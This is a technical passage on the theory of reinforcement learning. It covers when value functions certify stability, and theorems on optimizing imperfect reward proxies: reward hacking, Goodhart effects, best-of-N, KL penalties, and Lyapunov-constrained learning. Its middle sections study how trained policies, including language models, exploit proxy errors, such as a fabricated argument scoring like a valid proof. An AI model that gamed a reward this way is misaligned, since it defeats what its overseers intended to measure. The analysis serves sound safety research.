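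At γ = 0.2, the controller lets x grow because later costs are heavily discounted. From x = 1, bringing the state to zero at once costs 5. Holding it at 1 costs 2 per step, for a discounted total of 2.5. Letting it grow by a factor of 1.382 per step has a discounted total of 2.236. The value function is exact and the controller is optimal for the stated objective, but the state moves away from zero forever. The value rises with it, from 2.236 to 4.271 in the first step.

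The Bellman equation shows when this happens. Write g for the cost of the next step and x′ for the next state. Then V(x) = g + γV(x′), and rearranging gives

V(x′) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − g] / γ

The value therefore falls only where the step cost exceeds (1 − γ) times the current value. In the example with γ = 0.2 and x = 1, the step cost is 1.382 and 0.8 times the value is 1.789, so the value does not fall.

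*Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) turns this comparison into a sufficient condition. Under mild assumptions on the costs, the optimal value function is a Lyapunov function if the value at every state is at most C times the lowest possible cost of a step from there, for some C below 1/(1 − γ). *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) derives a similar condition for random systems in continuous time, where the running cost must exceed the discounted value by a sufficient margin far from the goal.

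Robotics groups often use discount factors close to 1, but the optimal policy can still fail to reach the goal. Suppose hovering over a socket costs 0.1 per step and inserting the peg has a one-time cost of 20. With γ = 0.99, hovering forever has a discounted cost of 0.1/0.01 = 10, so the optimal policy never inserts the peg. The value stays at 10 because the cost of each step is exactly (1 − γ) times the value. How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the costs and dynamics of the task.

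In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) show that when the system is linear and the costs are quadratic, a discounted value function is a Lyapunov function for an imaginary system in which every step also shrinks the state by a factor of √γ. It therefore certifies that the imaginary system converges, but the real one may still diverge. For example, if γ = 0.2 and the real state grows by a factor of 1.382 per step, the imaginary state is multiplied by 0.447 × 1.382 = 0.618 per step, so it converges while the real state diverges.

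A system can also converge to the goal when its value function doesn't certify that it will. Gaitsgory and colleagues studied a system with two state variables in which, at γ = 0.334, every path converges to the goal although the exact value rises at some states. In another two-variable system, de Brusse and colleagues found that the optimal controller is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. An existing test based on the value function confirms stability only for γ of at least 0.97, and their improved test lowers that threshold to 0.30. They also proved that adding a suitable quadratic term turns the value function into a Lyapunov function exactly when the system is stable. Long and colleagues train a neural network to supply such a correction for more complicated systems.

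### Value functions of policies that succeed

A different choice of reward gives a more general positive result. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, start from a policy and a set of goal states. In the simplest version of their design, the reward is 1 for every step spent in a goal state and 0 for every other step. The total discounted reward V can then be at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Their candidate certificate is the shortfall from this maximum:

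W = 1/(1 − γ) − V

W is never negative. It is zero if the system is in the goal and will stay there, and larger when the goal is further away.

Abate and colleagues proved that W is a valid supermartingale certificate under three assumptions about the policy:

- The system starts in an invariant set.
- From every state in this set, it reaches the goal with probability 1.
- The expected number of steps to the goal is at most H from every state in the set, with the same H for all of them.

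W then falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) in expectation at every step outside the goal. The proof is short:

1. Outside the goal the immediate reward is 0, so V(s) = γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state.
2. The expected rise in V is therefore E[V(s′)] − V(s) = (1 − γ)E[V(s′)].
3. The system will collect a reward of at least 1 on reaching the goal. If that takes T more steps from s′, its discounted worth is at least γ^T.
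4. The expected value of T is at most H − 1, since one step has already passed. Because γ^T is a convex function of T, its average is at least γ^(H−1), however much T varies.

V therefore rises, and W falls, by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1).

This certificate proves that the system keeps returning to the goal. If the system never leaves the goal under the policy, the certificate also proves that it arrives and stays. In one of the paper's examples, a controller halves x at each step and random noise shifts it by up to 0.1 in either direction. From x = 100, the system reaches the interval from −1 to 1 in seven steps and stays there. With γ = 0.99, W is 6.79 at the start and 5.85 one step later, a fall of γ⁶, or 0.94.

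The full theorem covers a much wider range of tasks, including repeatedly visiting several places while avoiding others. Abate and colleagues describe such tasks with pairs of sets, A and B, where a system that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. In expectation, W must fall at states that are in A but not in B, must not rise at states outside both, and may rise at states in B.

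For some of these tasks, the reward depends on knowing which states the policy will never leave, and Abate and colleagues say that computing these sets is generally unrealistic. Their alternative design needs only the task description. It gives a reward in B and a penalty in the rest of A, and it discounts only the steps that have a reward or penalty. If the system may spend an expected 100 steps in A before reaching B, and γ is 0.99, the reward must be at least 176 times the penalty. Abate and colleagues leave open how well standard learning algorithms would work with this unusual discounting.

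The theorem assumes that the policy reaches the goal with probability 1, which is what an engineer would want the certificate to prove, so it can't establish that a doubtful policy works. It does provide a candidate certificate, because the exact W will pass the check if the policy works as assumed. The proof comes from checking the supermartingale conditions on W directly. If they hold, the guarantee is valid however W was found, even if nobody can confirm the theorem's assumptions separately.

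Abate and colleagues tested both reward designs in a maze of 20 by 20 cells. A move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight tasks, they took one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that doesn't, computed the exact value functions, and checked the conditions at every reachable state. The conditions held for all eight policies that succeed with probability 1 and failed for the other eight. These results agreed with the success probabilities computed by PRISM, an established verification program.

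The unsuccessful policies had success probabilities between 2% and 83%. This type of certificate doesn't distinguish a policy that succeeds five times in six from one that almost never succeeds, because it concerns only success with probability 1. The tests confirm the theory in a small setting where the transition probabilities are known and the values are exact rather than learned. Abate and colleagues leave open how estimation errors would affect the results.

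A failed check is also harder to interpret when the value function is learned, because the failure may come from errors in the network's estimates rather than from the policy. If the values are exact and the theorem's other assumptions hold, a failure means that the policy doesn't reliably succeed. The check also requires a model of how the system moves, to compute the expected value of W at the next state. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) develops a certificate-based method for systems with unknown transition probabilities, but the method depends exponentially on one of its parameters, and whether this can be improved is an open problem.

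### The precision a learned function would need

The guaranteed fall in W shows how accurate a learned value function would have to be. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the policy needs up to 100 steps on average to reach the goal. The guaranteed fall per step is

0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0037

on a scale that goes up to 100. Now suppose that the network's estimate of V is off by at most e at every state. In the worst case, the estimated W is e too low at the present state and e too high at the next one, which hides 2e of the fall. The estimate is certain to fall only if 2e is less than 0.0037, so e has to stay below about 0.0018. This is about one part in 54,000 of the full scale, and it has to hold at every state in the invariant set.

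A different discount factor doesn't help much. The table gives the limits for several values of γ, with H still at 100.

| γ | Largest possible W | Guaranteed fall per step | Limit on the value error | Limit if the policy never leaves the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.000003 | 0.0000015 | 0.000015 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0018 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.00045 | 0.45 |

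With γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has almost no present value, so V is nearly flat far from the goal. With γ = 0.999, each step of delay discounts the reward less. For H = 100, the guaranteed fall is largest at γ = 0.99.

The last column is more favourable because a policy that stays in the goal collects the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ), instead of the minimum of 1 that the general proof assumes. The guaranteed fall is γ^(H−1), which is 0.37 for γ = 0.99, and an error of up to 0.18 is safe. Many robot tasks allow the policy to stay in the goal. For example, an inserted peg usually stays in. An error of 0.18 on a scale of 100 is still a strict limit for a neural network to meet everywhere.

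An undiscounted measure tolerates a larger error. The expected number of steps to the goal falls by 1 per step in expectation, so an estimate that is off by less than half a step everywhere must also fall in expectation. On a scale of 100 steps, half a step is 0.5% of the range. However, the estimate must be for the policy in use, not for the demonstrator whose data trained the network.

These limits are sufficient but not necessary. A network that overestimates V by 5 at every state has a large error, but it cancels when one state's value is subtracted from another's, and adding a constant to W restores its lower bound. The error changes the decrease only if it differs between a state and its likely successors. These differences are often small where the network's output is smooth, but they can be large at contact, when a tiny movement separates a jammed peg from an inserted one.

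The usual training methods reduce a critic's average squared error on the states that the robot visits, which doesn't control its largest error. If the error is 0.001 at 999,999 states and 10 at one, the average squared error is about 0.0001, but W may rise sharply at that one state. Checking directly that W decreases, with software that covers every state in a region, is therefore more practical than trying to prove that the value error is small enough.

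Gaitsgory and colleagues considered controllers that are only approximately optimal, under the same condition that makes the exact value function a Lyapunov function. If the controller's error at each state is a small enough fraction of the value there, the system still converges to the goal. If the error has a fixed minimum size instead, the system is only guaranteed to reach a neighbourhood of the goal, and the neighbourhood grows with the error. This may be good enough for a robot parking in an open space, but not for one inserting a peg, where stopping within a millimetre of the socket is a failure.

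## Theorems on optimizing an imperfect measure

Choosing the option with the highest score favours options whose scores are too high. Suppose a robot can grip a peg in 100 equally good ways, and a learned measure scores each grip with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the top-scoring grip's score is about 2.5 too high on average, although the grip is no better than the rest. With 1,000 grips the excess is about 3.2. Taking the maximum creates this bias even though the measure is unbiased for each grip. Q-learning, a method that trains critics on the highest of several estimates, tends to overestimate values for the same reason.

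If the grips' true worth also has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 100 grips scores about 3.5 on average, half from true worth and half from error. Selecting with a perfect measure would have yielded a grip worth 2.5 on average instead of 1.8. Errors of this kind therefore reduce the benefit of selection but don't reverse it, and optimization does harm only under further conditions.

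### Average error and worst-case error

If a measure is within ε of the true value everywhere, the option with the highest score has a true value at most 2ε below the best available, because its score may be up to ε too high and the best option's score up to ε too low. John Wentworth gave this argument in a comment on a blog post, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to raise it. Wentworth argued that the standard examples of the law involve measures that are badly wrong outside familiar conditions, rather than slightly wrong everywhere.

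Training usually controls only the average error on familiar data. Suppose a reference policy, such as the one that produced the training data, leads to each of a million outcomes with equal probability. A measure gives one worthless outcome a score of 1 instead of 0, and scores all the others correctly, at 0.9 or below. Its average squared error is one in a million, but a policy that maximizes the score produces the worthless outcome every time.

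Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use an inequality that connects the two kinds of error:

average error under the new policy ≤ √(C × average squared error under the reference policy)

up to a constant factor in their version. C is the *coverage coefficient*. For each outcome, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, then average this ratio over the outcomes of the new policy. The inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds an average of products by the averages of the squares. If the policies are identical, C is 1. For the policy that always produces the worthless outcome, C is a million and the bound is 1, which is exactly the error. If no outcome becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, C is at most 100 and the average error is at most 0.01.

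An optimization target can work despite errors at states that training never makes common, whereas a single violation can void a certificate. But engineers rarely know in advance which states training will leave uncommon. A target is also harder to check. Software can test a certificate's conditions without a true reward, because they involve only the function and how the system moves, but finding a state that a target overrates requires knowing the state's true value.

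### Proxies that are safe for every policy

A *proxy* is a reward that stands in for the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

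This safety disappears when policies can be random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If all randomized policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or rank them all as equal. (The true reward itself must distinguish between at least two policies.) The proof rests on the fact that a policy's return is linear in its visit counts, the discounted numbers of times it takes each action in each state:

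1. Around any policy that takes every action with some probability, small adjustments can shift the visit counts in every direction that the environment allows.
2. Treat the two rewards as arrows in this space, keep only the parts along allowed directions, and rescale both to length 1.
3. If the arrows differ by an angle θ, moving a small distance along the first arrow minus the second raises the first return in proportion to 1 − cos θ and lowers the second by the same amount.

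Even a tiny angle between the proxy and the true reward leaves some change of policy that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because that group still allows small changes in every permitted direction. But a finite list of policies with at least two different sets of visit counts always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

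Under this strict definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even when the difference is negligible and training would never move from one to the other. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible change of policy, but it doesn't predict how often or how badly training will go wrong.

### Goodhart's law and early stopping

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the blog post, uses the same geometry to explain why true reward often rises before it falls. The possible visit counts form a shape with flat sides. While a policy is inside the shape, following the proxy's arrow also raises true reward if the angle between that arrow and the true reward's arrow is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side, training has to turn and move along it, and the new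 direction may lower true reward.

In a simplified example, a robot has up to 60 minutes to divide between cleaning a kitchen and cleaning a bathroom, and the two coordinates are the minutes it spends on each. The proxy assigns a value of 2 to each minute in the kitchen and 1 to each minute in the bathroom, while the true values are 1 and 2. The angle between the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) is about 37 degrees.

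| Stage of training | Kitchen | Bathroom | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hour is full | 40 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 60 | 0 | 120 | 60 |

Training first adds kitchen and bathroom time in a 2 to 1 ratio, which improves both returns. Once the hour is full, the proxy can rise only if the robot moves time from the bathroom to the kitchen.

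This picture leads to a stopping rule for an engineer who knows an upper limit θ on the angle. At each stage, the engineer divides the increase in proxy return by the distance moved in the space of visit counts, and stops training when this rate falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. Below that threshold, the direction of training is more than 90 degrees from some reward within θ of the proxy, so further training could lower the true return. In the example, the rate is 2.24 until the hour is full and 0.71 afterwards. The threshold is 1.34, so training stops with a true return of 80.

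Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards. True reward dropped after an initial rise in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is designed to prevent a drop for every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed limit on the angle is too small.

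The angle is hard to estimate for a learned measure. One of the researchers explained, in reply to Wentworth, that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, whereas real data come from only a few of them. Two rewards can therefore be almost identical on the training data and still have a large angle between them.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

The simplest way to optimize a measure is *best-of-N*, which means generating N candidates from a reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score. It involves no training. Suppose 10% of a language model's answers are good, with a true reward and a score that are both 0.9. One in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1, and the rest are worthless and score 0.

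| Candidates | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A set of 100 candidates almost certainly contains a good answer and rarely contains one with a falsely high score. As the set grows to 100,000, the selected answer's score keeps rising, but an answer with a falsely high score is almost certain to be present and to be the one selected.

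Huang and colleagues proved that this pattern can arise for any measure with some error. Best-of-N makes an answer at most N times as likely as under the reference policy, so C is at most N, and the harm from errors is at most about √N times the measure's root-mean-square error. They also constructed cases where the harm grows at this rate. A second source of loss, the chance of drawing no good answer, shrinks as N rises, so the best N balances the two.

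Even with the best N, the guarantee improves more slowly than the measure. Reducing the root-mean-square error a thousandfold lowers the bound on the loss only about a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues showed that best-of-N can't do better in general. It can do better under a stricter condition, that no single answer is much rarer under the reference policy than under the policy best-of-N has to match.

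They proposed *inference-time pessimism*, which accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold controlled by a setting β. In the example, with β = 0.09, the method returns the worthless high-scoring answer about one time in 900, and drawing more candidates doesn't increase that share. The guaranteed limit on its loss shrinks in proportion to the measure's error. Apart from constant factors, no method that relies only on sampled answers, their probabilities and their scores can improve on this in the worst case. However, the ideal β depends on the measure's error and the coverage, which an engineer may not know.

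### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers who train a language model on a reward model's score usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is usually β times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over outcomes sampled from the new policy. The policy that maximizes the average score minus this penalty gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β).

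Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, wrote the score as true worth plus an error. They found that whether this penalty is enough depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. The tail is *light* if it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve, and *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve.

Optimization helps if true worth and error are independent and both have light tails. The factor exp(score/β) then splits into exp(worth/β) and exp(error/β), so the policy shifts towards high true worth just as it would if the measure were exact. If both are standard normal and β is 0.5, the average true worth and the average error each rise from 0 to 2. As β approaches zero, the average true worth rises without limit, assuming true worth has no upper bound.

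With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can have a very high average score and still be almost identical to the reference policy. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and a new policy raises that chance to 10/t. This adds about 15 to the average score, whatever the value of t. For t = 1,000, these errors occur 1% of the time and the KL divergence is about 0.15. For t = 100,000, they occur 0.01% of the time and the divergence is only about 0.002. The divergence is roughly the new probability of these errors times the logarithm of the factor by which it increased. As t grows, the probability shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the divergence goes to zero. With the exponential tail e^(−t), by contrast, adding about 10 to the average score this way requires a divergence of about 10, however large t is.

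If true worth has a light tail, the extra score in the heavy-tailed case is all error, because a policy so close to the reference policy has almost the same average true worth. Kwa and colleagues proved that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. They also tested two open reward models on random text and one of them on text from a chatbot. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous.

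Progress measures often output values between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails but doesn't make the KL penalty sufficient. Suppose a false success scores 1 and occurs once in a million attempts under a reference policy whose average score is 0.5. A policy that always produces this false success has a KL divergence from the reference policy of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. If the penalty coefficient β is below about 0.036, that policy scores higher than the reference policy even after the penalty.

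Light tails also don't protect against errors that depend on true worth. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true worth is standard normal and the measure is exact except for mediocre candidates, those worth between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Candidates that score above 5 then have an average true worth of only about 0.4, because almost all of them are mediocre ones with large errors. If every candidate had errors of this size, the average would rise to about 1.2, since good candidates would sometimes benefit from lucky errors too. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true worth tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is 1, because the mediocre candidates worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since stricter selection stops improving the result.

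The crucial assumption is therefore that error and worth are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a flawed proxy can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. They argue that training favours whichever is easier to produce. This is a hypothesis rather than a theorem, but it would explain why true quality can still fall in experiments when the reward model's scores are light-tailed.

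### Guarantees near a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replaced the strict definition of hacking with a more practical one. They require only that the proxy and the true reward correlate positively over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short journeys under ordinary driving, but optimizing average speed led automated cars to block the motorway's entry ramps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its corrected reward is not hackable.

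Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the improvement in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the coverage coefficient minus 1. It is calculated from how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The limit doesn't apply to policies that visit states the reference policy never visits.

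The proof splits the proxy, in standard units, into r times the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees that true reward has risen.

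The same inequality shows that the proxy can't rise by more than √χ². If r = 0.8, the proxy must rise by more than 60% of that maximum to prove an improvement, and if r = 0.99, by more than 14%. When the lower limit on the true improvement is positive, it certifies that the policy is better than the reference policy, even though the proxy was also the optimization target. An engineer can estimate r by having people judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The divergence is harder to calculate. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it with another neural network, whose errors can weaken the guarantee.

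The chi-squared divergence penalizes rare outcomes much more heavily than the KL divergence. For the policy that always produces a one-in-a-million false success, the KL divergence is 13.8 and χ² is 999,999. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that KL-penalized training can fall short of the best achievable guarantee for any choice of β.

The penalty also has to account for the states that a policy reaches. Chatbot developers usually penalize changes in word choice, and this is equivalent to penalizing changes in the states reached when each conversation is a single response. In longer tasks, small changes in each action can add up to a large change in the states reached. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that nearly every penalty on action probabilities alone fails to give a general lower bound on true reward.

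In their simulated insulin controller, for example, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it favored giving slightly less each time. A policy that did this stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

| Training method | Median true reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
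| Reference policy, no further training | −72.6 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The results for each penalty use the strength that gave the highest true reward. An engineer who couldn't measure true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

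## Learning algorithms that enforce a Lyapunov condition

A progress measure can also constrain a policy that is learning to maximize some other reward. In the simplest version, the measure is a Lyapunov function and must fall at every step. Some algorithms permit only actions or policy updates that satisfy this condition. Others add a penalty for violations to the *loss*, the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

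### Switching among controllers that make progress

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) restricted the agent to actions that satisfy the condition. The designer supplies a function L that is positive outside the goal region and a few controllers that each lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ per step until the system reaches the goal. The agent learns only when to use each controller. L is therefore a ranking function whatever the agent chooses, and the system reaches the goal within L(start)/Δ steps, rounded up.

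Perkins and Barto's main example is a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth to build up energy. In their units, the pendulum has energy 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright, and L is 2 minus the current energy. Pushing in the direction of motion adds energy. When the energy reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top. Perkins and Barto gave four agents different options and trained each in 25 separate runs, limiting each trial to 900 seconds.

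| Agent's options | First ten test trials that reached the goal | Average time, first ten (seconds) | Average time, last 1,000 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only controllers that add energy | 100% | 25.4 | 21.0 |
| The same, plus constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 | 19.8 |
| Constant torques only | 82.4% | 222 | 19.5 |
| Constant torques and a balancing controller, no coasting | 50.4% | 584 | 18.7 |

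The constrained agent was reliable from the start but ended up slowest, because the fastest way to swing up involves pushing against the motion near each turning point. This briefly reduces the energy, which the constraint forbids.

The second agent had a guarantee of reaching the goal only while exploring. During training it took a random action on 10% of steps, so on at least 5% of steps it chose a controller that adds energy. Perkins and Barto proved that such occasional progress is enough to reach the goal with probability 1, if L is bounded and the trial lasts long enough. In test trials the agent took no random actions, and some trials timed out.

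The first agent's guarantee holds however wrong its learned value estimates are, because they only affect which safe option it chooses. The guarantee would also hold if a neural network made the choice. However, the designer has to know L and the controllers in advance, and the pendulum model used to design them has to be accurate.

### Enlarging a safe region with a statistical model

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) relaxed the requirement for an accurate model. Its algorithm starts with a rough model, a candidate Lyapunov function v, and a policy that is stable in a small region around the goal. It learns the model's errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. It uses these to compute u(x, a), an upper limit on the value of v after action a in state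 x.

No computer can check a continuous region point by point, so the algorithm checks a grid. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and let K be a limit on how quickly the one-step change in v can vary with the state. A fall of more than Kτ at every grid point then implies a fall everywhere in between. The ideal update chooses the policy π with the largest certified region:

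maximize c over policies π and levels c

subject to u(x, π(x)) − v(x) < −Kτ at every grid point x where v(x) ≤ c

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trajectory that starts where v is at most c leads to the goal without leaving that region. The result assumes that, with the same probability, the true dynamics stay within the model's uncertainty limits at all states and actions simultaneously. It also assumes limits on how sharply the dynamics and the policy can change. Very close to the goal, v is smaller than Kτ and cannot fall by that much, so the method must assume that the initial policy is stable there.

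Solving this problem exactly is intractable, so the practical algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Train a neural policy to minimize estimated cost plus a penalty on u(x, π(x)) − v(x) + Kτ.
2. Freeze the policy and find the largest c for which the grid check passes.
3. Collect a measurement inside the safe region where the model is least certain, with the current policy as a backup.
4. Update the model.

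The guarantee can hold despite neural approximation because it comes from the check in step 2 rather than from step 1. If training produces a bad policy, the certified region shrinks, and the engineer can return to the previous policy. The check also protects against a bad choice of v. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a discounted value function as v, which may rise at some states, but the check would fail at those states.

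In their experiment, the algorithm trained a small neural network to balance a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, the theorem's uncertainty limits were so wide that learning would have been slow, so the researchers used limits of two standard deviations instead. These give high confidence at each state separately, but the theorem requires high confidence at all states together.

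The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum's angle and speed require 10,000 points, and a drone with 12 state variables would require 10²⁴.

### Keeping expected costs within a budget

A Lyapunov function can also limit harm on the way to a goal. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks with a constraint cost d, such as 1 for each obstacle a robot hits, and a limit d₀ on its expected total. They start from a policy π_B that respects the limit and construct a function L that is zero at the end of the episode, never negative, and satisfies

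d(x) + E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) at every earlier state x

L(x₀) ≤ d₀ at the starting state x₀

L works like a remaining budget. Each step's cost plus the expected budget after that step must not exceed the current budget. Summing these inequalities over an episode shows that any policy satisfying them has an expected total cost of at most d₀.

To leave room for improvement, the algorithm spreads the unused budget over the episode. Suppose the limit is 5 and the current policy hits 2 obstacles on average in 60 steps. L is then the expected number of future hits plus ε = (5 − 2)/60 = 0.05 for each expected remaining step. The next policy solves a small problem at each state:

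minimize Σ π(a|x) Q(x, a)

subject to Σ [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] Q_L(x, a) ≤ ε

The sums run over actions, Q is the expected main cost after an action, and Q_L is the corresponding expected budget. The new policy then replaces π_B, and the algorithm recomputes L.

Chow and colleagues proved that, when the transition probabilities are known and the calculations are exact, every updated policy stays within the limit if the starting policy does, and performance on the main objective never gets worse. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a policy that hits no obstacles in nine episodes and 50 in the tenth still meets a limit of 5.

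In the neural versions, networks estimate the expected constraint cost and the remaining time, and the guarantee holds only if their errors are low. Small errors at each step can add up, so if the budget inequality fails by 0.05 at every step, a 200-step episode can exceed the limit by 10.

Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a 25-by-25 grid in which 5% of moves went in a random direction. With exact calculations, their policy iteration method stayed within the limit at every obstacle density they tried. The neural versions started from randomized policies, so the theorem's assumption of a safe start may not have held. Once they found a policy within the limit, though, all later policies stayed within it. Policies trained with the usual alternative, a penalty for exceeding the limit, exceeded it more often during training. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*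 (2019) notes that such a penalty ensures safety only once training has converged, and that the 2018 algorithms do not extend easily to continuous actions such as motor torques.

### Adding a Lyapunov term to the loss

Methods that learn a Lyapunov function and a policy together usually start without a trusted function or an accurate model of the dynamics. They collect state transitions and penalize those on which the function does not decrease. This makes the Lyapunov condition more likely to hold where there is plenty of data. The condition can still fail at states that training never sampled, so a low loss does not prove that it holds everywhere.

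Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, proposed to replace the infinitely many inequalities of a Lyapunov proof with a single one. Let c be a cost that measures distance from the goal, and let L lie between two fixed positive multiples of c. According to their theorem, the expected cost goes to zero from every relevant starting state if, for some α > 0,

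average of [L(s′) − L(s)] ≤ −α × average of c(s)

where the averages cover the states visited over an infinitely long run. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of states settles to a unique long-run distribution.

This assumption makes the inequality useless as evidence. Once the distribution has settled, L has the same average before and after a step, so the left side is zero, as Han and colleagues' own proof shows. The inequality can then hold only if the long-run average cost is already zero, which is essentially what the theorem is supposed to establish. The proof also assumes that the probability density of the states stays bounded, which is impossible if the state settles exactly at the goal.

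With finite data, the left side can be nonzero, but the inequality can then hold even for a policy that fails. Suppose L equals the cost, α is 0.01, and a policy steadily lowers L from 100 to 20 in 20 steps, then gets stuck. Over 200 steps, L falls by an average of 0.40 per step, which exceeds the required 0.24. The inequality is violated only over a longer run, such as 2,000 steps, where the average fall is 0.04 and the requirement is 0.20.

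Han and colleagues tested their method on a cart-pole, simulated legged robots, a robot arm and models of gene networks, and reported that the learned policies could recover from some disturbances and changes in the system. These results are evidence of robustness in those simulations, but they do not establish the stability guarantee in the title. *Battery Model Calibration with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) nevertheless repeated the claim, adopting the method partly because it "has been proved to be able to learn policies with guaranteed stability".

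Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, extended this approach by learning the Lyapunov function directly from violations. Their method, POLYC, needs fresh data from the current policy. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to reuse data from earlier policies. Their function L(s, a) depends on the action as well as the state, and its loss averages

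max(0, −L(s, a)) + max(0, [L(s′, π(s′)) − L(s, a)]/Δt + μ)

and adds the square of L at the goal. Here Δt is the time between states and μ is the required rate of decrease. The old data supply s, a and s′, but the current policy π supplies the next action. The policy's own loss includes a similar penalty when L falls too slowly.

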